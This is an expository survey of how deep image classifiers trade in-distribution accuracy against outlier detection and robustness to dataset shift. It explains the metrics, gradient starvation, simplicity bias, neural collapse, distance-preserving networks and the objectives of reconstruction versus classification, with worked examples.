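# The trade-off between classification accuracy and robustness to outliers and dataset shift in deep classifiers

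## What accuracy, outlier detection and robustness to dataset shift mean

A deep classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns probabilities that sum to 1 to a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its in-distribution accuracy, which is the share of correct labels on new test data from the same source as the training data. This accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier behaves on inputs from other sources. A network trained only to predict the label, known as a discriminative classifier, can ignore information that doesn't help with that task, even though the same information might help detect an unfamiliar object or identify a familiar one in a strange place. A model trained to account for the whole input keeps that information but often classifies less accurately.

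### An unknown animal and a known animal in a new place

Wildlife photographs provide an example of dataset shift. Biologists leave motion- or heat-triggered cameras, called camera traps, in the wild and collect far more photographs than they can sort by hand. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 of these photographs from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier on ten locations, then tested it on photographs from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. The error rate was 20.83% at the old locations and 41.08% at the new ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap.

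This is dataset shift: the classes stay the same, the data around them change, and the classifier should still recognise them. Beery and colleagues kept to one region so that the species would not change, and they left never-before-seen species for later work. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) added them, with a new region and animals absent from the training data. An elk in front of a camera whose classifier has only the classes "bobcat" and "coyote" is an outlier, and any label it gets will be wrong. (The American photographs remain in use: *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photographs from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.)

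A classifier should refuse to label the elk, but it should still label a coyote at a new waterhole "coyote". *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction with a self-driving car trained in sunshine, which should still recognise a car in snow but should reject a deer if it has no class for deer. Most of the literature calls the change to snow covariate shift and the appearance of the deer semantic shift, but uses "out-of-distribution" for both, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

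A system built to do one of these jobs can get worse at the other. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors easily mistake shifted examples of known classes for outliers. Bai and colleagues trained an existing detector on handwritten digits plus an unlabelled mixture of digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. It separated the clothing almost perfectly and classified 97.88% of clean digits correctly, but only 88.10% of corrupted ones. Its training objective pushed as much of the mixture as possible to the outlier side, including corrupted digits as well as clothing. When they required a wider margin around the clean digits, accuracy on corrupted digits rose to 96.51% and accuracy on clean ones barely changed.

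Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found the pattern across several detectors, some of which lost about 15% in accuracy under slight noise. They argue that outliers and shifted known classes can look alike, so penalizing confidence on the outliers also lowers confidence on the shifted photographs. They also propose a changed objective and report that it removes the drop in accuracy. So this particular conflict seems to depend a good deal on how people have written the objective.

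The border between the two cases is not fixed. A photograph too dark for any biologist to name the animal still belongs to a known class, but the sensible response is to refuse to classify it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) treats such shifts as a continuum, from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task ill-posed, with no agreed point at which a classifier should stop answering. One definition in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the border open by counting as outliers whatever the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to.

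### How to measure each property

An outlier detector gives every input a score, with higher scores for inputs that look more like outliers, and flags those that score above a threshold. Researchers throughout the field measure detection performance by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

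Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a simple detector that flags inputs when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the detection score was still 90% because real digits usually received even higher confidence. The score measures only ranking, so it can be high even when the classifier's confidence is far too high on outliers.

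The detection score can also overstate a detector's usefulness when outliers are rare, as *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows an unlisted species, and a detector flags 90% of these outliers and 5% of the other photographs. Out of 10,000 photographs, it catches nine outliers and raises about 500 false alarms, although its detection score may well be around 95%. Many papers therefore also report the share of outliers the detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass (lower is better).

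The basic measure of robustness to dataset shift is accuracy on the shifted data, but an average can hide low accuracy on some groups. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, most birds appear on the expected background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that standard training reaches 88.8% in-distribution accuracy there but a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%, meaning the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label only in data like the training set. The bird's shape is a core feature, which predicts the label on any background. In a classic example of reliance on a shortcut, the commercial recogniser that Beery and colleagues tried gave "cow" a score of 0.99 on an alpine pasture but missed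 cows on a beach.

Classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to be more accurate under shift, so a gain on shifted data may just mean the classifier is better overall. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

Calibration is a third property. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be right. To compute the expected calibration error one sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

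$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are correct, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were badly overconfident. In one training run, the error on test labels fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Later work suggests that this trade-off between accuracy and well-calibrated confidence is not a general rule. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's class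 scores by one fitted number, removes much of the remaining calibration error without changing the classifier's accuracy.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be poor at detecting outliers, because calibration compares confidence with how often the label is right, and for the elk no label is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about which label applies from uncertainty about whether any does. Ordinary photographs that contain several objects produce a lot of uncertainty about which label applies, and detectors based on that uncertainty scored only around 60% at telling such photographs from real outliers. Conversely, a cat-dog classifier may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane has the features that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

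These properties differ from adversarial robustness, which concerns tiny changes to an input that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. Shifts such as snow or a new camera occur without an attacker. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which adversarial robustness did not carry over to dataset shift. The theorems that show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness concern adversarial robustness.

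### What the losses reward

Most of a classifier's layers form its encoder, which turns a photograph x into a list of numbers called features. A last layer turns the features into one score per class, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities p(y|x), where y is the label. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x) for the correct label, averaged over the training set. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01 on the correct label gives a loss of 4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. Once the classifier gives nearly all its probability to the correct label, the loss can barely decrease further.

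A reconstruction objective instead measures how well the photograph can be rebuilt from its features. A second network, the decoder, produces the rebuilt image, and the loss is the reconstruction error, commonly the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The error reaches zero only if the features retain enough information to restore every pixel, including those that show grass.

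A likelihood model assigns a probability density p(x) to photographs, and training raises that density on the training set. The density must total 1 over all possible photographs, so raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere. Researchers usually report the result as bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one input value. An uncompressed colour photograph takes 8 bits per value, and a better model uses fewer.

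The two aims meet in the joint likelihood of photograph and label. By the product rule of probability, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

The first term is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. It rewards putting probability on the right label, however common or unusual the photograph is. The second term rewards modelling the photographs themselves well, including details such as fur, rocks and lighting, and does not involve the label. A discriminative classifier trains on the first term alone. Adding the second does not affect label predictions if a separate network models it, but it matters when the two terms share parameters, such as a common encoder, because the features then have to serve both. A joint objective combines terms like these, often with a weight that sets the balance between them.

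### Bayes' rule with two species

The same joint likelihood also splits the other way, into p(x|y) p(y). A generative classifier models the photographs of each class, p(x|y), and gets the label from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

In a simple example, bobcats and coyotes are equally common, and a single number x represents each photograph, such as muzzle length on an arbitrary scale. The values of x follow a bell curve centred on 0 for bobcats and 4 for coyotes, both with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 3, the coyote curve has height 0.242 and the bobcat curve 0.0044, so the probability that the animal is a coyote is 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.0044), or 98.2%. If nine in ten animals were bobcats, that probability would be about 86%.

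Now let an elk walk past, with x = 8.

| Photograph | x | p(x given bobcat) | p(x given coyote) | Probability of "coyote" | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable coyote | 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 98.2% | 0.123 |
| Ambiguous animal | 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 50% | 0.054 |
| Elk | 8 | 0.000000000000005 | 0.00013 | over 99.99999% | 0.00007 |

Neither species produces muzzles like the elk's, so both likelihoods are tiny. Bayes' rule divides one likelihood by the sum of both, so the label's confidence depends only on their ratio, and the coyote likelihood is still billions of times higher than the bobcat likelihood. The elk therefore gets the most confident label in the table. But p(x), the average of the two likelihoods, shown in the last column, is more than a thousand times lower for the elk than for the probable coyote. A detector that used only label confidence would flag the ambiguous animal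 and accept the elk.

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) distinguish the same three cases in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, a study of invertible networks that compute the exact likelihood of an input. They add that a discriminative model of p(y|x) tends to be most accurate near the boundary between classes, where mistakes matter, and to get worse far from it, which is the argument for keeping p(x).

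Detecting outliers by their low p(x) is not guaranteed to work, because the probability that an input is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x|outlier) / p(x), and nobody knows the numerator in advance. Li and colleagues point out that p(x) also changes with the units or coordinates used for x, while this ratio does not. In their small example, normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and outliers follow one around 2. The exact model of the normal inputs is not the best detector, because it assigns low density to values far below 0 even though outliers tend to lie above 0. A model centred far below 0 fits the normal inputs badly but ranks the outliers better.

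### Logistic regression and naive Bayes

In the two-species example, the logarithm of the odds on "coyote" is 4x − 8, a straight line. Logistic regression fits such a line directly to the labels, without modelling the bell curves. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared it with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that reaches the same sort of boundary by modelling each feature separately within each class, as if the features were independent given the class. Naive Bayes maximises the joint likelihood and logistic regression maximises the conditional likelihood, so their log-likelihoods differ by the term log p(x).

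With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. It converges to the best linear classifier, while naive Bayes converges to a linear classifier that is the best one only if its assumptions suit the data. With little data, naive Bayes can be more accurate. For n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples to get near its limit. Naive Bayes can need only on the order of log n, provided that enough of the features carry information about the class and some further conditions hold, because it only has to estimate simple averages, which converge quickly.

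Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small datasets. On most, as predicted, naive Bayes was more accurate with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. On a few, logistic regression never caught up, mainly because the dataset had too few examples for it to do so.

The proof of this result compares two ways of fitting the same family of models, and the generative one loses accuracy to the extent that its model of the input is wrong. This is narrower than the claim, often based on the result, that generative classifiers must be less accurate. A deep discriminative network and a deep generative one are rarely two fits of the same family, and a richer model of the input might lose less accuracy.

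## What training only for the label leaves out

Unlike logistic regression, a deep classifier learns its own features, and the loss influences which ones it learns. Cross-entropy favors any feature that raises the probability of the correct label, but its gradient shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Once a few features are enough to classify the training set, the network can therefore fail to learn others. Training only for the label also tends to make the features of examples in the same class more similar, which affects how well a detector can spot outliers.

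### How the gradient runs out

Networks learn by gradient descent: at each step, every parameter moves in proportion to the slope of the loss. With two classes, the slope depends on the margin m, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. Softmax gives the correct label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to the margin has the size

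$$\left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=1-p$$

The gradient from each example is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, some 75 times smaller. It scales the gradient for every feature, so a feature that the network begins to learn only after the margins have grown gets hardly any gradient, however informative it is.

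Suppose that in 100 photographs of bobcats and coyotes the background indicates the right species 95 times and the animal's shape indicates it every time. Each feature takes the value +1 or −1, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. At the start all margins are 0, and each photograph contributes 0.5 to the gradient that increases the weight on shape, for a total of 50. Suppose the network then learns the background first, because texture is easier to compute than shape. With the background alone, the loss is lowest when the margin is log 19, or about 2.9, on the 95 photographs and −2.9 on the five exceptions. Each of the 95 now contributes 0.05 to the gradient and each exception 0.95, for a total of 9.5. A network with many parameters can also memorise the exceptions, perhaps by a twig in the corner of each picture, which reduces the gradient almost to zero.

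| Stage of training | Margin on the 95 | Margin on the 5 exceptions | Total push towards shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Background learned | 2.9 | −2.9 | 9.5 |
| Exceptions memorised as well | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |

The network can still learn shape. The loss on the exceptions keeps changing the weights until the network fits them, so a linear classifier with only these two features would eventually rely on shape if it trained for long enough. A network relies too little on shape when it fits the exceptions another way, or when training stops too early.

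### Experiments in which networks ignore a useful feature

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues defined it more precisely in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Under their definition, the background starves shape if strengthening the background feature weakens the trained network's response to shape. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy with two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap in the same examples. The proof also assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. Real networks don't meet this assumption, so the evidence for gradient starvation in them comes from experiments.

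In the simplest of these experiments, a small network was trained to separate two crescents of points in a plane. It used both coordinates when the crescents interlocked, but after the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a narrow gap made one coordinate sufficient, it used only that one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

A harder test used coloured handwritten digits. The label shows whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network trained with cross-entropy reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while one trained the same way on grey images reached 73.0% in the test. Since colour matches at most 90% of the training labels,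 the network presumably memorised some exceptions too, as in the last row of the table.

Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared size of the scores, which stops the margins from growing and so keeps the gradient from vanishing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned colour. On blank images that carried only the reversed colour, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the unpenalised network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test data, as was customary for this benchmark, so the 68.4% indicates what the penalty can do but is not an estimate of what an engineer would get.

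They also tested classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities, with blond men making up only 0.85% of the training set. Cross-entropy gave 94.61% average accuracy and 40.35% worst-group accuracy. A variant of the penalty, with four settings tuned for this task, gave 91.64% and 83.24%. In-distribution accuracy thus fell by about three points while worst-group accuracy rose by more than 40, even though the objective included no model of the input.

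Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they controlled how complex each feature was. A single threshold on a simple feature separates the classes, with negative values for one class and positive values for the other, while a complex feature alternates between the classes in five or seven bands and needs several thresholds. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values across the test examples, which breaks the link between those features and the label. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled but did not change when all the complex features were, even when there were 249 of them and each predicted the label perfectly. The networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

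The same thing happened when four standard image networks were trained on pictures that stacked a handwritten 0 on a car or a 1 on a truck. The networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the bobcat example, with a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and complex features that were always right. The networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data, where 100% was possible, and the shuffling test showed that they used only the simple feature. They reached 98% to nearly 100% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions without the complex features. Neglecting those features reduced in-distribution accuracy as well as robustness. This neglect can also occur with losses other than cross-entropy. The accompanying theorem, for a network with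 one hidden layer, uses the hinge loss, which drops to exactly zero once the margin is large enough.

Most of the datasets are artificial, which weakens this evidence. Researchers test the idea on images put together from parts because there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature", as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The celebrity photographs are an exception, and *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

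The bias also has a benefit. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the test data share the dominant features of the training data, ignoring the weaker ones may protect the network from overfitting. A method that makes a network learn more features could therefore lower its in-distribution accuracy.

### Whether the neglected features are absent or only unused

A classifier that ignores shape may never have learned to compute it, or its encoder may compute it while the last layer gives it no weight. The difference matters because an engineer can refit a last layer in minutes. Last-layer retraining tests this directly by freezing the encoder and fitting a new last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water. If worst-group accuracy rises sharply, the encoder already computed the core feature. If it doesn't,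 the feature may be missing or may be present in a form that a linear layer can't use.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran a related test on an invertible network, one whose input can be recomputed exactly from its output. The network has as many outputs as inputs, but the classifier uses only a few of them, as class scores, and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the ignored outputs from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. With the scores of a 3 and the ignored outputs of a 7, the new image looks like a 7 but has exactly the class scores of the 3. The ignored outputs also contained usable information about the class, since a new classifier trained on them alone recognised digits even better than the original class scores did.

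They explain this by splitting the information that an input x carries about its label y. Write z_s for the class scores and z_n for the ignored outputs:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored outputs add once the scores are known. Minimizing cross-entropy raises I(y; z_s). When the scores determine the label, the last term is zero, even if the ignored outputs also contain enough evidence to determine it. The loss does not move that evidence into the scores, where it would be useful if a shift destroyed the evidence they were based on.

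To produce such a shift, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to every training digit, at a position that indicated the class. An ordinary residual network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of digits without the pixel. Its error was 87.8% when each class had its own background texture in training and the test textures were random. The invertible network did somewhat better, with errors of 57.1% and 73.7%.

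They then changed the network's objective by training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored outputs and training the network to make that prediction fail. This forces the evidence for the label into the class scores. A likelihood term for the ignored outputs kept training stable. The errors fell to 34.7% and 60.0%, a large improvement, but still poor for digit classification.

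An invertible network can't discard anything, so this result doesn't show what an ordinary network discards. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied standard classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an image generator to rebuild each photograph from only its 1,000 class scores, or logits. The generator restored the colours, the textures and much of the background of the particular photograph, which would have been impossible if label-only training discarded everything but the class. It lost left-right orientation, the exact positions of objects and their number, such as how many hockey players were on the ice. Some of that loss may come from training on mirrored and shifted copies, which teaches a network to ignore orientation and position.

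Four people compared 64 reconstructions and found those from the more accurate of two ordinary classifiers closer to the original in 52.7% of cases. This suggests that the more accurate classifier kept slightly more detail, though the result is hardly better than chance. They more clearly preferred reconstructions from a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, choosing them over those from an ordinary network of the same design in 76.5% of cases.

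These reconstructions do not necessarily contradict Jacobsen and colleagues, who also found that an ordinary ImageNet network can give nearly the same class scores to images with entirely different content. Among natural photographs, the scores vary with background and colour, and a generator that has seen many photographs can use small variations in the scores to recover these details. An image constructed to match a given set of scores need not follow the same pattern. A detail that a powerful generator can recover from the scores may also have no influence on which score is highest.

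Networks may also fail to learn some features at all. In the theorem by Shah and colleagues, the weights on the complex feature stay close to their random starting values, so a new last layer could make little use of it. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) reports that deep classifiers have a strong tendency to become invariant to features that do not distinguish the classes. Ordinary classifiers still keep a good deal of colour, texture and background, because cross-entropy doesn't penalise this, but it also doesn't reward learning a feature that is hard to compute and doesn't improve prediction of the training labels.

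### How an outlier lands on a known class

Many outlier detectors flag an input whose encoder features lie far from those of every class. This fails if the encoder maps an elk to the same place as the coyotes, because no calculation on the features can then separate them. This problem is known as feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with two clouds of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squashed the plane nearly to a line and mapped a point far from both clouds onto one of them.

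Their explanation concerns networks that end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training objective for these networks includes the term log |K + σ²I|, where K is a matrix of similarities between the features of the training examples and σ² is a noise level. This term shrinks as the features become more alike, so training favors encoders that produce similar features. Cross-entropy has no such term, and the proof does not apply to it.

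Classifiers trained with cross-entropy show a different kind of contraction, called neural collapse. As *MahaVar* (2026) defines it, the spread of the features within each class shrinks towards zero, so that every training example of a coyote ends up at nearly the same point. The class averages also become equally far apart, and the weights of the last layer line up with them. Complete collapse requires training long after the training error has reached zero, but the tendency appears earlier. Neural collapse describes only where the training examples go, and researchers disagree about whether it helps or hurts the detection of outliers.

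In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They found that layers with more neural collapse detected outliers better (a correlation of 0.77) but provided worse features for classifying new classes (−0.60). They therefore trained a network with both kinds of layer. In the encoder, an added term pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, which keeps the classes spread out. A later layer with a fixed geometry encourages collapse. The full network classifies in-distribution images and detects outliers, while the encoder alone provides features for new classes. The experiments on new classes measure transfer, so they don't show how either layer would handle familiar classes under dataset shift.

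Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite for detection. Adding a loss that pulls features towards the centre of their class raised accuracy but lowered the average outlier detection score from 94.8% to 93.7%. This evidence is weak because the difference is small, the only training set was CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the detector had already seen examples of one of the three kinds of outlier in the test. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also holds that such collapse helps classification but makes the model miss some very simple outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) instead treats collapse as an aid to detection, and detects outliers in a separate part of the network to avoid disturbing the classifier.

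The two camps cite the same earlier study, by Haas and colleagues, for opposite conclusions about neural collapse. Harun and colleagues write that the study showed that rescaling the features causes collapse and thereby improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) says the study found that collapse harms detection and that the rescaling partly repairs the damage.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of outliers. Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, where an outlier is easy to spot. But they also mean that the encoder has dropped the variation within each class, so an outlier that differs from coyotes only in those dropped features will fall in the coyote cluster. Collapse would then make some outliers easier to detect and others harder, and an average over a few test sets could show either a benefit or a harm.

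### Networks that preserve distances

If the trouble is that distant inputs can end up with the same features, one remedy is to forbid it. This needs no generative model. The encoder f has to satisfy, for any two inputs x and x′,

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

with positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

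Residual networks come close to preserving distances between inputs because each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input and passes on x + g(x). If g never changes by more than c times the change in its input, and c is below 1, then the distance between two of the layer's outputs is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between the inputs. Spectral normalization enforces this limit by scaling down the layer's weights when they grow too large.

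SNGP, a method from 2020, combines this constraint with an approximate Gaussian process instead of the usual last layer. Van Amersfoort and colleagues propose DUE, which uses a different approximation. They object that SNGP's uncertainty estimates become too low as the training set grows. In a small example, its uncertainty far from the data was large with 1,000 training points and almost zero with a million. An older method, DUQ, encourages the same property with a penalty on the network's gradients, which is slow to compute. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained all three methods on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as outliers.

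| Method | Relative running time | In-distribution accuracy | Outlier detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1 | 96.2% | 93.2% |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Five standard networks, averaged | 5 | 96.6% | 96.7% |

DUE gains 2.6 points in detection over the standard network and loses 0.6 points of accuracy, with almost no extra running time. SNGP's gain is about as large as the statistical error, though these figures come from the designers of a competing method. Averaging five ordinary networks beats every other entry on both measures but takes five times the computation. This result counts against the view that accuracy and outlier detection must conflict, since the five networks have no constraint on distances and no model of the input.

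Another comparison in the same study shows a larger gain but is harder to interpret. Without the constraint, two Gaussian-process classifiers had detection scores of 49.8% and 87.6%. With it, both reached about 96%, and their accuracy rose by about two points. But the constrained versions also used a newer and better network design, so the constraint can't account for all of the improvement. The standard network in the table, which has the newer design without the constraint, scores 93.2%.

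The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that reduce an image's resolution do not preserve distances. They also set the limit c to 3, although the lower bound above requires a value below 1. They chose 3 because it was the lowest limit that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which suggests that stricter limits do reduce it. A plausible reason is that the constraint preserves distances between pixel values, and two photographs of the same coyote, one at noon and one at dusk, can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a coyote and a bobcat in the same light. If the encoder kept all such distances, the last layer would have to do much of the work of recognising the animal.

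## What training to reconstruct the input costs a classifier

A reconstruction objective rewards features that cross-entropy leaves out. But an encoder usually produces far fewer numbers than a photograph has pixels, so it has to drop some information, and squared error rises least when it drops whatever changes the pixels least. Sunlight on grass changes thousands of pixels, while the shape of an ear, which may distinguish a bobcat from a coyote, changes only a few. The encoder will therefore tend to keep information about the sunlight over the shape of the ear.

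### A code with room for one feature

Suppose that each input consists of two uncorrelated numbers with an average of zero. One, the background, has a variance of 9 and no bearing on the label. The other, the shape, equals the label, which is +1 or −1, so its variance is 1. A linear encoder has to summarise both in a single number, called the code. One linear layer then predicts the label from the code and another rebuilds the input. The joint objective is

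$$\text{loss}=\text{label error}+\lambda\times\text{reconstruction error}$$

where both errors are average squared differences and a larger mixing weight λ puts more weight on reconstruction.

If the code keeps the shape, it predicts the label perfectly but loses the background, so the reconstruction error is 9 and the loss is 9λ. If the code keeps the background, the best guess for the label is 0, with an error of 1. Losing the shape adds a reconstruction error of 1, so the total loss is 1 + λ. The two losses are equal when 9λ = 1 + λ, so λ = 1/8.

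| λ | Loss if the code keeps the shape | Loss if the code keeps the background | Better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.05 | Shape |
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | Either |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Background |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | Background |

A code that mixes the two inputs never does better than the better of the two unmixed codes. The best code therefore switches abruptly from one to the other as λ passes 1/8, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. For a background with variance v > 1, the switch happens at λ = 1/(v − 1). With a variance of 100, a λ just above 0.01 is enough to remove the label from the code.

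With a two-dimensional code, both inputs fit, the loss is zero for every λ, and the conflict disappears. The conflict in this example thus requires both a code that is too small and a loss that values features by their variance. (Likelihood training has a related imbalance, because the label is a tiny share of what the model has to account for.)

### How well reconstruction and classification agree on real images

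Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, solve the same problem for any number of pixels, classes and code dimensions. Their joint loss is

$$\mathcal L=\|W^\top V^\top X-Y\|^2+\lambda\,\|Z^\top V^\top X-X\|^2$$

Each column of X is an image, and the matching column of Y is its label. V encodes each image as K numbers, from which W predicts the label and Z reconstructs the image.

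The best encoder depends on the principal components of the images, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. After rescaling the components to equal size, one keeps the K leading eigenvectors of

$$H=U^\top\left(Y^\top Y+\lambda X^\top X\right)U$$

where each column of U contains the values of one rescaled component across the training images. Each eigenvalue is the amount by which keeping that direction lowers the loss. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues per training example are 1 + λ for the shape and 9λ for the background, which again gives the switch at 1/8. At λ = 0 the solution is ordinary least squares, the usual linear fit to the labels. As λ grows it approaches principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance and ignores the labels.

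The best encoder is the same for every λ only if the K leading eigenvectors of XᵀX and of YᵀY span the same space. This means that the images and the labels have the same main patterns of variation across the training set. Balestriero and LeCun found that real datasets never meet this condition, so they also define a measure of partial alignment. It is essentially the share of the label signal that a linear classifier can get from the top k components:

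$$\mathrm{alignment}(k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\|Yu_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|Yu_i\|^2}$$

where uᵢ is the i-th column of U. In the two-input example this is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2.

They computed the measure on seven datasets. For images without a background, classification and reconstruction were well aligned even when the code had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100, which divides photographs like those in CIFAR-10 into 100 classes instead of ten. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, alignment rose only in proportion to the size of the code, and full alignment required a code with as many dimensions as the input.

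A test with a deep classifier supports this linear analysis. Balestriero and LeCun filtered the TinyImageNet photographs before training to keep only some of their principal components. A network trained on the top components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the bottom components, which account for only 20%, reached 55%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap. The bottom components also did better in tests on other datasets, except those without backgrounds.

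The variance of natural images falls off very quickly from one component to the next, so the bottom 20% of the variance covers many more components than the top 90%. This comparison shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to what helps classification, but it does not show that a typical low-variance component is more informative than a typical high-variance one.

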